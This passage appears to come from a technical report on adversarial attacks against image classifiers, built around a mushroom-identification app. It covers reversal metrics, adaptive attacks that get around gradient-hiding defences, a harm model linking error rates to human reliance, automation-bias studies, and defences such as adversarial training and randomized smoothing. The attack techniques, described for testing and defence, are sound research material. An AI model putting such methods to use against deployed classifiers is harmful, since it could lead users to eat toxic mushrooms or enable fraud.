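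The simplest measure is how far the original label falls in the classifier's ranking. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It had a very high fooling rate, but the original label never fell below third place, and in almost all cases the top two labels swapped. PGD, which takes repeated small steps, pushed the original label much further down. A tester who used only DeepFool on the mushroom app would mostly find out which species came second on the clean photograph. That is useful only if the second species is edible rather than another toxic one.

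Mopuri and colleagues also measured how far apart the old and new labels are in meaning. They used Wu–Palmer similarity, which places words in a tree of categories and checks how far down the tree two of them still share a branch:

similarity(a, b) = 2 × depth of the nearest shared category / (depth of a + depth of b)

An error counted as serious only if the similarity was below 0.7, though other users could set a different limit. By this measure, DeepFool did little damage. The most damaging attacks were generally universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every photograph and tend to push many different images into a few labels. With one such pattern, GoogLeNet used only 17% of the available categories to label 50,000 photographs. In a mushroom app, if those few labels were edible species, a single pattern could reverse the advice for most toxic mushrooms. If they were toxic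 species, it would cause many false alarms. Testing for reversals in only one direction could miss the problem completely.

Similarity of meaning fails for look-alikes, however. The models in Quesma's test sometimes mistook the death cap for the grisette, *Amanita vaginata*, which is edible. In an invented tree with both species at depth 10 and their shared genus at depth 9, their similarity is 18/20, or 0.9, so an attack that changed the label from death cap to grisette would count as harmless. Changing it to fire engine would count as serious, although that error would not lead anyone to eat the mushroom. The reversal rate keeps the structure of this measure but replaces the similarity limit with the table d, so an error counts when the two labels lead to opposite actions.

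The third measure, visual similarity, can help a tester decide where to look. The network's last layer has a list of weights for each label. Mopuri and colleagues compared these lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. About 95% of label pairs scored below 0.1. Brain coral and jackfruit have little in common in meaning, but they scored 0.23, and DeepFool changed the label of a photograph from one to the other. A tester with white-box access could calculate this score for every pair of a toxic and an edible species and attack the highest-scoring pairs first. The tester would still need to run the attacks, but the scores could help find risky pairs that a mushroom expert might not think of.

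Which network was safest also depended on the measure. ResNet-152 had the least confusion in meaning and the most visual confusion. All four networks are old and none was specialised in fungi, so the rankings matter less than the fact that they changed with the measure.

Judging answers by their meaning also makes it possible to test a commercial service whose list of labels is unknown. In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) proposed that an attack on a photograph of a mug should count as successful if the classifier returns "turnip" but not if it returns "cup". They altered images without using the label list of a real-world classifier, submitted the images to it, and judged whether its answers still fitted the picture. An exact comparison of labels would not have worked, because the service might never use the word "mug". Nor could it have shown the patterns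 they found in the meanings of the wrong answers. A tester looking for reversals can use the same design but must assign an action to each answer, including vague ones such as "fungus".

*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), a study of misleading words placed in pictures, counts every wrong label equally as a successful attack, on the grounds that any misclassification could do harm in a critical use. This is reasonable for road signs, where most confusions change what the driver should do. For mushrooms, it would make the hornbeam bolete look like one of the most dangerous species in Quesma's test.

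The same study found that the new label sometimes differed from the word in the picture. A card reading "chanterelle" beside a death cap might make the classifier name some other edible mushroom. A test that looked only for "chanterelle" would record a failed attack, although the user would get the same bad advice. Mopuri and colleagues suggest counting near misses of this kind for targeted attacks, and grouping labels by the decision they lead to counts them automatically.

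### Why a good result may be wrong

A low reversal rate can mean that the classifier is hard to fool or that the attack was weak, as the single-step attacks were in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's tests. An attack's strength also depends on its settings. Mopuri and colleagues found that raising the learning rate made one of their attacks do more damage on all three of their measures, although very high values visibly distorted the image. Readers therefore need to know an attack's settings, as well as its name, to judge the result.

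Defences can hide the gradient that an attack needs without making the label any safer. The linear classifier from the earlier example gave a photograph a score of +1.00, meaning "toxic". Suppose its developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A very small change to a pixel now almost never changes the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero everywhere. An ordinary gradient attack multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it leaves the photograph unchanged and the test records no reversals at any budget.

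An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that lowers the score. If the values are evenly spread, only one in eight crosses a rounding boundary, but each of those jumps by 16, so the average change is still 2. The score falls by about 1.18, as it did without the defence, and the label becomes "edible".

An attack designed around a known defence in this way is an adaptive attack. If the system crops each photograph at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many crops. If the system declines to answer when its top label has a share below 70%, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes will usually fail, so the attacker must continue until the false label's share reaches 70%. The tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence, since a developer can rarely keep its design secret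 for the life of a product.

Some simple checks can expose a hidden gradient. With no limit on ε, an attacker could replace the death cap photograph with one of an edible mushroom, so an attack that still fails at a huge ε is faulty. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, the white-box attack is not making use of the attacker's extra access to the model. An attack is also suspect if many small steps do worse than one large step, or if raising ε makes no difference. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the attack was the best possible.

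Even when an attack is strong, an average can hide large differences between species. Suppose the 180 toxic photographs in the example show ten species, with 18 photographs each. The overall rate of 33% could mean that the attack reverses about a third of the photographs of every species, or that it reverses all 54 photographs of three species, including the death cap, and only six of the other 126. A safety decision would be very different in the second case. Testing each species separately requires enough photographs of each. If a set of 300 contains only six death caps and the attack reverses none of the 300, the upper limit on the reversal rate is 1% for the whole set but 39% for death caps.

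Developers often report results only for clean photographs, meaning ones no attacker has altered, and sometimes only for clean photographs that are also well composed. Finlayson and colleagues showed with medical classifiers that good accuracy on clean images gives little reassurance about an attack. Accuracy on clean images can itself be overstated if every mushroom in the test is mature, whole and well lit. In the *npj Science of Food* study, accuracy collapsed for mushrooms that were partly hidden, badly lit, cleaned for the kitchen or still at the button stage. iDNES.cz's *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést* points out that people often find mushrooms in such conditions in a forest. When SRF tested apps that scan live video, the suggested species kept changing as the camera moved. A test of such an app needs a rule for which suggestion counts, and the safest is to count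 a reversal if the app shows an edible name for a toxic mushroom at any point.

The last source of error is testing the classifier apart from the product around it. Without the lookup table, the tester can only count changed species names. In the example, the name changes in 83% of cases but the advice changes in 33%. The table can also cause reversals. If biologists rename a species and the classifier returns the new Latin name while the table has only the old one, the lookup fails. An app that shows no warning when a lookup fails would then present a correctly identified deadly mushroom as if it were harmless. A tester would find this error only by running the whole product, from photograph to advice.

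The form of the answer also matters. Quesma let nine models reply freely to 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species. GPT-6 Astra named the right species 32% of the time, down from 54% when it had to return only Latin names, but all its wrong answers included a request for more evidence, such as a photograph of the underside. So did 81% of the wrong answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model. Across all nine models, Quesma found only one error with no warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled a deadly brown roll-rim as a shiitake. An app that keeps only the first Latin name discards these warnings, so a model's good results in a chat window do not carry over to the app.

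## Estimating the harm as reliance grows

Tests measure how often a classifier is wrong, but the same error rate can lead to very different amounts of harm depending on reliance, the share of labels that people or programs act on without an independent check. A classifier that labels 5% of toxic mushrooms edible would poison nobody if every user had an expert check the mushrooms before cooking, but it could poison many people if no user did.

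### A simple model

The model below estimates how many times a year people treat a toxic mushroom as edible because of a label. It is a rough sketch that helps show which inputs matter, not a forecast.

reversals acted on = N × R × [q × r + (1 − q) × e]

N is the number of photographs of toxic mushrooms that users submit in a year, and R is reliance (in the last section, R was the reversal rate). An attacker has altered a share q of the photographs. The app labels a share r of the altered photographs edible, and a share e of the unaltered ones. The part in square brackets is therefore the chance that the app labels a photograph of a toxic mushroom edible.

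The value of r is slightly higher than the reversal rate from a test because it also includes photographs that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. If those stay wrong under attack, a reversal rate of 58% and an ordinary error rate of 5% give an r of about 60%.

Suppose an app labels 100,000 photographs (N), of which attackers have altered 0.1% (q). Suppose also that the attack succeeds on 60% of the altered photographs (r) and that the app reverses the label on 5% of the others through ordinary error (e). These figures are invented. The app then labels 60 of the 100 altered photographs edible and makes 4,995 ordinary reversals among the other 99,900. The more people rely on the app, the more of these wrong labels they act on.

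| Reliance | Attacked reversals acted on | Ordinary reversals acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2,498 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 4,496 |

Attacks cause about 1% of the reversals in every row. They cause more reversals than ordinary errors only when q × r is larger than (1 − q) × e, or equivalently when q is larger than e / (r + e). Here that threshold is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%, so attackers would have to alter more than about one photograph in thirteen.

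This threshold falls as the classifier improves. It is 16.7% when e is 12%, roughly what Quesma measured for the two most accurate chatbots in its first round. It is 0.8% when e is 0.5%, and 0.08% when e is 0.05%, where the same 100 altered photographs would cause more reversals than all the ordinary errors combined. A developer who has almost eliminated ordinary errors therefore has more reason to think about attackers than one whose app is often wrong.

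The next step is to weight each reversal by its harm. The invented cost matrix for foragers put the harm at 1,000 for eating a deadly mushroom and 50 for a mildly toxic one. If one ordinary reversal in ten involves a deadly species and the rest involve mildly toxic ones, the average harm is 145. An attacker who wants to hurt people would choose a deadly species every time, so the harm per attacked reversal is 1,000. At a reliance of 0.9, the 54 attacked reversals do 54,000 units of harm and the ordinary ones about 652,000. Attacks cause about 1% of the reversals but almost 8% of the harm, and weighting by harm lowers the threshold for q from 7.7% to 1.2%.

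Acting on a reversed label is not always fatal. *Mushrooming Risk* (Claypool, 2024), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, cites national data on about 133,700 mushroom poisonings over roughly two decades, of which about 700 did significant harm and 52 were fatal. An assessor who counted every such reversal as a death would greatly overstate the danger for most species, though not for death caps.

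False alarms need a separate calculation, with N as the number of photographs of edible mushrooms and separate values for the other inputs.

### When harm grows faster than reliance

If the other inputs stay the same, raising reliance from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies every figure in the table by 4.5. In practice q may rise too, because an attacker gains nothing from a false label that nobody acts on, and so has more reason to target a system that people rely on more.

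If the number of attackers rises in proportion to reliance, q goes from 0.1% at a reliance of 0.2 to 0.45% at 0.9, and the number of attacked reversals goes from 12 to 243, about 20 times as many. This part of the harm grows with the square of R because reliance increases both the number of attackers and the number of labels that people act on. At a reliance of 0.9, there are still far more ordinary reversals, about 4,480. The total therefore grows by a factor of only 4.7, and an assessor who looked at it alone would miss the faster growth in attacked reversals.

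The growth could also be sudden. Suppose a false insurance claim pays 1,000, and an altered photograph costs 300 to prepare, succeeds 60% of the time if nobody checks it, and always fails if somebody does. The attacker's expected income per photograph is 600 × R, which exceeds the cost only when reliance (R) is above 0.5. An insurer that raised the share of claims it pays automatically from 40% to 60% could go from no attacks to a great many. An absence of attacks while reliance is low is therefore poor evidence about what will happen as it grows.

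Sharing one model among many products also increases the risk that many people are harmed at once. Suppose ten apps with equal numbers of users each depend on a classifier that has a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor. If the apps use ten separate classifiers, one app is affected on average, and it is almost impossible that all ten are. If they share a single classifier, there is a one in ten chance that every user of every app is exposed. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but a hundred poisonings in one week are worse than a hundred spread over several years, because hospitals have few doses of some drugs and few livers to transplant.

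A shared model also lets an attacker target more apps with the same work. A perturbation that takes a month to develop may reverse labels in ten apps instead of one, so an attack that wouldn't be worth the effort against any single app may be worth it against all of them.

Users who doubt one app may consult another, but they can be wrong about how independent the two are. If each app's classifier calls 5% of toxic mushrooms edible and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.25% of toxic mushrooms. If both apps send the photograph to the same model, both will be wrong about 5%, and their agreement will make the user more confident. For two different models, the figure lies between these, because separately trained networks learn some of the same features.

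### How much a check is worth

So far the model has assumed that a check always catches a wrong label. If checks catch only a share c of them, the share of wrong labels that people act on is no longer R but

R + (1 − R) × (1 − c)

The first term covers the labels that nobody checks, and the second covers those that somebody checks and wrongly accepts.

| Share of errors a check catches (c) | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
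|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 30% | 76% | 85% | 97% |

When checks are poor, a system whose users verify four labels in five is nearly as dangerous as one whose users verify hardly any. The bottom row may be the realistic one for foragers who rely on their own judgement. In the survey of German laypeople described earlier, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, 67.9% were wrong or unsure about whether the death cap is edible, and only 32.1% judged it correctly. (The paper's discussion states that two-thirds thought it edible, but that figure includes everyone who was unsure.) Participants saw a photograph without a label, and an "edible" label might have swayed some of those who were right.

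The same table shows what happens if skills fade. People who let an app name their mushrooms for years may get worse at naming them, and new foragers may never learn. Suppose c falls from 90% to 30%. At a reliance of 0.9, the share of wrong labels acted on rises only from 91% to 97%, because few people were checking. But if users go back to checking four labels in five after a scandal, the share falls only to 76%, compared with 28% if their skills hadn't faded. These numbers and the extent of the fading are invented, but they show why an assessor shouldn't count on undoing the harm by reducing reliance later.

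### Whether experts catch wrong labels

Most measurements of c come from medicine, where researchers have tested doctors with wrong computer advice, using either errors they introduced on purpose or mistakes the system made itself. The tendency to accept such advice is called automation bias.

Doctors have good reasons to follow a classifier's advice. *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) had 302 doctors from 41 countries diagnose skin lesions from pictures. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they could see a classifier's probability for each possible diagnosis, according to HealthExec. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reported a similar gain for 41 clinicians, from 69% to 80%. The classifier alone scored 81%, so on average the clinicians did not improve on it. AI support has also helped radiologists find more cancers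 in mammograms and direct their attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

But the 2020 study also gave doctors faulty advice, which misled doctors at every level of expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much faulty advice reduced radiologists' accuracy. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a rating suggested by a supposed AI system for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

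| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't translate directly into a value for c. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare the results with unaided reading, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been hard to read. The system was also simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. BI-RADS also has more categories than there are decisions. A patient can be sent home under either of two neighbouring ratings, so not every wrong rating was a reversal.

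A trial published in July 2026 avoided two of these problems by using a commercial system and testing the same readers without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten specialists first read the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the system's prompts. The test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the system. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cancers slightly less often and slightly more briefly when using the system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same trial.

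In this trial, the typical reader accepted the system's wrong all-clear in 61% of these cancers, even though reliance was nominally zero because a specialist looked at every image. A hospital that assumed R = 0 because a doctor always checks would expect no harm from such errors. These figures are rough because the trial was small and the assisted round always came second.

False alarms did less damage. For 14 healthy patients whom the system had flagged, readers were right more often with the system (39%) than without it (21%). The researchers suggest that people may dismiss a false alarm but not notice a false all-clear, since a missing prompt gives them nothing to examine. If this holds elsewhere, c is lower for false all-clears, the more dangerous kind of reversal. In Dratsch's study, however, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that rated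 an image as worse than it was.

Other recent studies found smaller effects. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) is especially relevant to reversals because it examined decisions as well as ratings. Trainee radiologists chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings when a chatbot's risk estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Most of the drop was among early-stage trainees, while advanced trainees stayed about as accurate. The difference in ratings was smaller, at 72.7% against 62.0%, and could be due to chance.

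Warnings do not necessarily prevent overreliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees sometimes changed a rating because they trusted the AI more than themselves, and sometimes because it had pointed out something they had overlooked, so a changed rating is not always a sign of blind trust.

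All these experiments contained many more errors than a good system would make, which could raise or lower c. Readers who saw an error in every third or fourth case might have become suspicious, while those who see one in a thousand have no reason to. People are also worse at finding things that are rare, as an attacked photograph would be. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) notes that accurate computer prompts reduce this effect in mammography but that inaccurate ones lead people to miss more cancers.

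### Whether experts notice an attack

None of those experiments involved an attacker. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested whether radiologists could spot images altered to fool a classifier. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. These networks removed signs of cancer from mammograms that had them, or added them to healthy ones. Of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the changes reversed the label in 42 of 44 cancers (95.5%) and 209 of 319 healthy cases (65.5%), or 69.1% overall.

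Five breast imaging specialists then sorted 436 images, half of them altered, into real, fake or unsure. Next, they studied 100 real images beside their altered versions and sorted 440 new images in the same way.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted: before → after training | Real images recognised: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
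| 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The share of fakes each specialist spotted is misleading without the last column. Before training, the second specialist found half of the fakes but also rejected 35% of the real images. If one image in a thousand were fake, that specialist would reject about 350 real images and have a 50% chance of catching the fake. The third found fewer fakes but accepted nearly every real image, which would be far more useful in a clinic. Training helped the second and third specialists find more fakes but made the least experienced one worse.

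The specialists judged only whether an image was real and did not make a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many altered images would have led to wrong treatment. In a hospital, they would also have had the patient's earlier scans and notes.

How much a human check helps also depends on the kind of attack. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch an attack that adds invisible noise, because the tumour is still clearly visible and contradicts the label. This is the strongest case for human checks, but it requires the expert to look at the picture before accepting the label. The 2026 trial suggests that experts look less carefully when the system reports nothing. If an attacker has removed the tumour from the picture, looking more carefully may not help at all. Checking the picture doesn't protect a forager who can't recognise a death cap from either kind of attack.

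### Poisonings after an app's advice

The documented harm from wrong mushroom labels comes from ordinary errors. Besides the Chinese and Czech cases described earlier, Claypool lists several from the United States. In 2015, a family of four in Oregon went to hospital after eating toxic mushrooms that an app had reportedly labelled as edible. In 2022, an Ohio man needed emergency treatment after an app misidentified deadly *Amanita* mushrooms from his back yard.

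A third case involved Google Lens, which identifies objects in photographs. It labelled *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, known as "the vomiter", as the parasol mushroom, *Macrolepiota procera*, and called it a "choice edible". The user and their spouse ate a panful and were ill for hours. This account comes from a friend's post in a mushroom group, so it is weaker evidence than a hospital record, but it shows how a wrong label led to wrong advice and then to people eating the mushrooms.

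Nobody tampers with a photograph in any of these accounts. In the model, they are all cases of e, with q at zero.

The Ohio man's case also shows that the model leaves out what people would have done without the app. He told a newspaper that he would not have picked the mushrooms if he hadn't had his phone, so in his case the app led to the poisoning. A wrong label makes no difference to someone who would have eaten the mushrooms anyway, but a correct warning might save that person's life. A full estimate would subtract the poisonings that an app prevents from those it causes. Nobody can do that from case reports, because people who heed a correct warning have no reason to call a poison centre.

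Experience can also lower reliance. The same man later told CNN that his app had labeled some other mushrooms edible and that he hadn't believed it. But most users will never have such an experience, and a long run of correct labels may make them rely on the app more.

### How likely attacks are

The input q is the hardest in the model to estimate, and researchers disagree about it. Sceptics doubt that anyone with a real goal would choose to attack a classifier, though they don't deny that such attacks work.

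Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used the stop sign to make this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Knocking the sign over requires no skill or computer and always works, whatever the light or viewing angle, whereas a subtle perturbation takes expertise and may fail on the actual car. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The poor results of sticker attacks on commercial cars, described earlier, have since strengthened this argument.

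Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with a change no person would notice, but found no compelling example. A subtle change can help an attacker because it makes the attack easier to deny and lets it continue for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually use a cruder method.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade such a detector,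 the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

They explain this by the money and effort an attack takes. Real attackers choose the easiest method that works, and the model is only one part of the system they have to beat. Facebook's spam filter, for instance, has several layers, and the early ones block attacks that need many queries. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attackers' own time. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, also starts from the observation that the threats academics study do not always match how companies use AI. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions,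 although the argument favours its own proposal to do without a dedicated defence.

The empty search by Apruzzese and colleagues is limited evidence that such attacks don't happen. The search is several years old, and on whether real attackers compute gradients, they said in a 2023 talk that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Incident records are also incomplete. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies Public Citizen's warning as a hazard in the entry *AI Mushroom Identification Apps Pose Deadly Risk Due to Misidentification*, because the news article it relied on reported no specific poisoning, although the Public Citizen report describes several. Successful attacks can also go unrecorded, since a victim of an invisibly altered photograph would know only that the app was wrong and would report an ordinary error.

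Attackers have fooled programs that judge images, if crude methods count. Gilmer and colleagues give two examples. Spammers put their advertisements into pictures designed to get past filters. People who illegally stream films or boxing matches crop the video, add a border or film a television screen so that copyright detectors don't recognise it. Both are reversals in the sense used here, because they turn "block" into "allow". Neither fits the usual test, which allows only changes to an existing image within a small limit, ε. The spammer makes a new picture from scratch, and the pirate can make obvious changes because viewers will tolerate them as long as they can still watch.

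The main reply to the sceptics is that the advantage of their simple methods often depends on whether a person is watching. Gilmer and colleagues consider a checkpoint with both a face recognition system and a guard. An attacker there would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses, because the glasses fool only the computer. If the operator removes the guard, fooling the computer is enough. The same applies when an insurer no longer has a doctor look at the photographs, or a warehouse no longer has an inspector beside the sorting line. Each of these changes removes a person the attacker had to deceive, so attacks on the label become more worthwhile as reliance rises. This supports the assumption that q grows with R.

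The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs an invisible perturbation. If nobody checks the images, a conspicuous patch or a photograph of a different mole may work. Invisible changes are most useful when nobody looks at the image at first but somebody may look later, as when an insurer audits a sample of claims. An assessor should therefore measure r with both crude and calculated attacks and use the higher figure.

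The answer to the dispute also depends on how the classifier is used. Nobody gains when a forager's own app is wrong, so q for that app is probably close to zero, and ordinary errors would then cause nearly all reversals. But when an insurer pays claims automatically, every claimant who submits a photograph stands to gain from a false label. If one claimant in fifty cheats, q is 2%. With the r and e of the mushroom example, attacks would then cause about a fifth of all reversals. If e were 0.5% instead, they would cause more than two-thirds.

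## Choosing safeguards

A developer can make the classifier harder to fool or change how its labels are used. The first approach helps mainly against attackers. Ordinary errors, which caused the documented mushroom poisonings, are mostly better handled by changing what happens after the classifier returns a label.

### Training on attacked photographs

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. In each round, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then trains it on the altered photographs with their correct labels. If an attack turns a death cap into *Amanita citrina*, the altered photograph goes back into training labelled as a death cap. The aim is to find parameters that minimise

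Σ max J(X + δ, y)

where J is the loss, as before, and the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget ε. Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few PGD steps. Each step needs its own gradient, so three steps make training roughly four times as much work.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four ImageNet models trained in this way with an ε of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows how many of 1,000 photographs each model labelled correctly, both with no attack and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same ε.

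| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

This is a large improvement on undefended networks, which returned the attacker's chosen label for at least 99% of photographs when Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked them with PGD. But the best of these four models is still wrong more than a third of the time under an attack too faint for most people to notice. The figures include every wrong label, so they don't show how many decisions would be reversed.

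Adversarial training also tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model correctly labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model correctly labelled 99.5% of unaltered ones. The loss was greater on CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures but 100 classes instead of ten. Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, the average loss was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. If finer distinctions increase the loss, an app that separates hundreds of mushroom species could become much less accurate.

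The harm model from the last section shows when adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents. Suppose it cuts the attack's success rate, r, from 60% to 20% but raises the ordinary error rate, e, from 5% to 6%. If attackers have altered 100 of 100,000 photographs of toxic mushrooms, it prevents 40 reversals caused by attacks and adds 999 ordinary ones. With these invented numbers, the defence reduces total reversals only if attackers alter more than about 2.4% of the photographs. It would probably make a foraging app more dangerous, though it might suit an insurer with many dishonest claimants.

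Defences are improving slowly. *S2O* (2026) describes a refinement that raised accuracy under attack by 2.2 percentage points for one network and 3.4 for another on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small, bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and complain that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

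A robust model can also place the boundary between two labels differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that split pairs of robust models, drawn from a set of four, so that one model favoured "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time on pictures made to split it from another model. The test guarantees an average of 50%, because whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest, which is more informative. On the same pictures, 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore protects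 against small changes to a photograph, but an attacker who can submit an entirely different picture isn't limited to small changes.

### Putting costs into the defence

Ordinary adversarial training penalizes a classifier equally for labeling a death cap as another deadly *Amanita* and for labeling it as an edible species. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed concentrating protection on harmful label changes. They argued that protecting every label equally is very hard and unnecessary, because only some changes benefit an attacker.

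Their method starts from a calculation that gives, for each wrong label k, a guaranteed lead m(k). This is the least by which the true label's score will exceed that of k after any perturbation within the budget. If m(k) is positive, no permitted perturbation can produce label k. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + α × average of log(1 + Σ C(y, k) · exp(−m(k)))

where C(y, k) is the entry in the cost matrix for labelling y as k, and α sets how much weight robustness gets. If the cost is zero, as when the app confuses two toxic species, that pair adds nothing and training spends no effort on it. For a single wrong label with a guaranteed lead of 5, the penalty is about 0.007 if the cost is 1 and 2.0 if the cost is 1000, so training keeps pushing the expensive label further away.

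Penalizing some errors more heavily during ordinary training isn't enough to stop attacks. Zhang and Evans found that classifiers trained this way, without any robustness method, also failed under attack. The toxicity penalty in Chiu and colleagues' mushroom model works the same way, so it may reduce accidental reversals but probably wouldn't stop an attacker.

Calculating the guaranteed lead takes a lot of computation, which limited Zhang and Evans to fairly small networks and two collections of tiny images. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, instead combined a cost matrix with ordinary adversarial training. One of their examples is a banknote reader, where a forger gains most from fooling the classifier about the highest-value notes. Their method offers no guarantee, and they accept that protecting one class may reduce accuracy somewhat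 on others.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee for much larger networks. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the label with the most votes. A small perturbation barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. The system can use the votes to calculate a certified radius, the perturbation size below which the winning label can't change.

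Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, give the formula:

radius = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the winner's share of the votes and p₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 15% becomes −1.04.

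If σ is 0.5, a photograph of a toxic mushroom might get 80% of its votes for the true species, 15% for another toxic species, 2% for the one edible species the app knows and 3% for other toxic species. The standard radius is then 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47. But the runner-up is also toxic, so switching to that label wouldn't change the advice. Xin and colleagues therefore replace p₂ with the highest share among the labels that the cost matrix marks as harmful. Here that share is 2%, and Φ⁻¹(0.02) = −2.05, so the radius against reversal is 0.25 × (0.84 + 2.05) = 0.72. A perturbation between 0.47 and 0.72 might change the species name but can't change the advice to "edible". This calculation needs only the model's outputs, so a buyer could apply it to an existing classifier without retraining.

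An app could get a larger radius by counting votes for the advice instead of the species. "Leave it" then gets 98% of the votes and "eat it" gets 2%, which gives a radius of 0.25 × (2.05 + 2.05) = 1.03.

These radii are small. They measure the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, alters each value by 0.0013, or about a third of a grey level out of 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so an attacker would reach the same total by changing about one value in nine by a single level. The perturbation that reversed the linear classifier in the earlier example changed every value by two levels, for a total of 3.0. A mark 20 pixels square that changes each value within it by half the scale has a total of 17, so the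 guarantee does not cover a sticker or a dab of dye.

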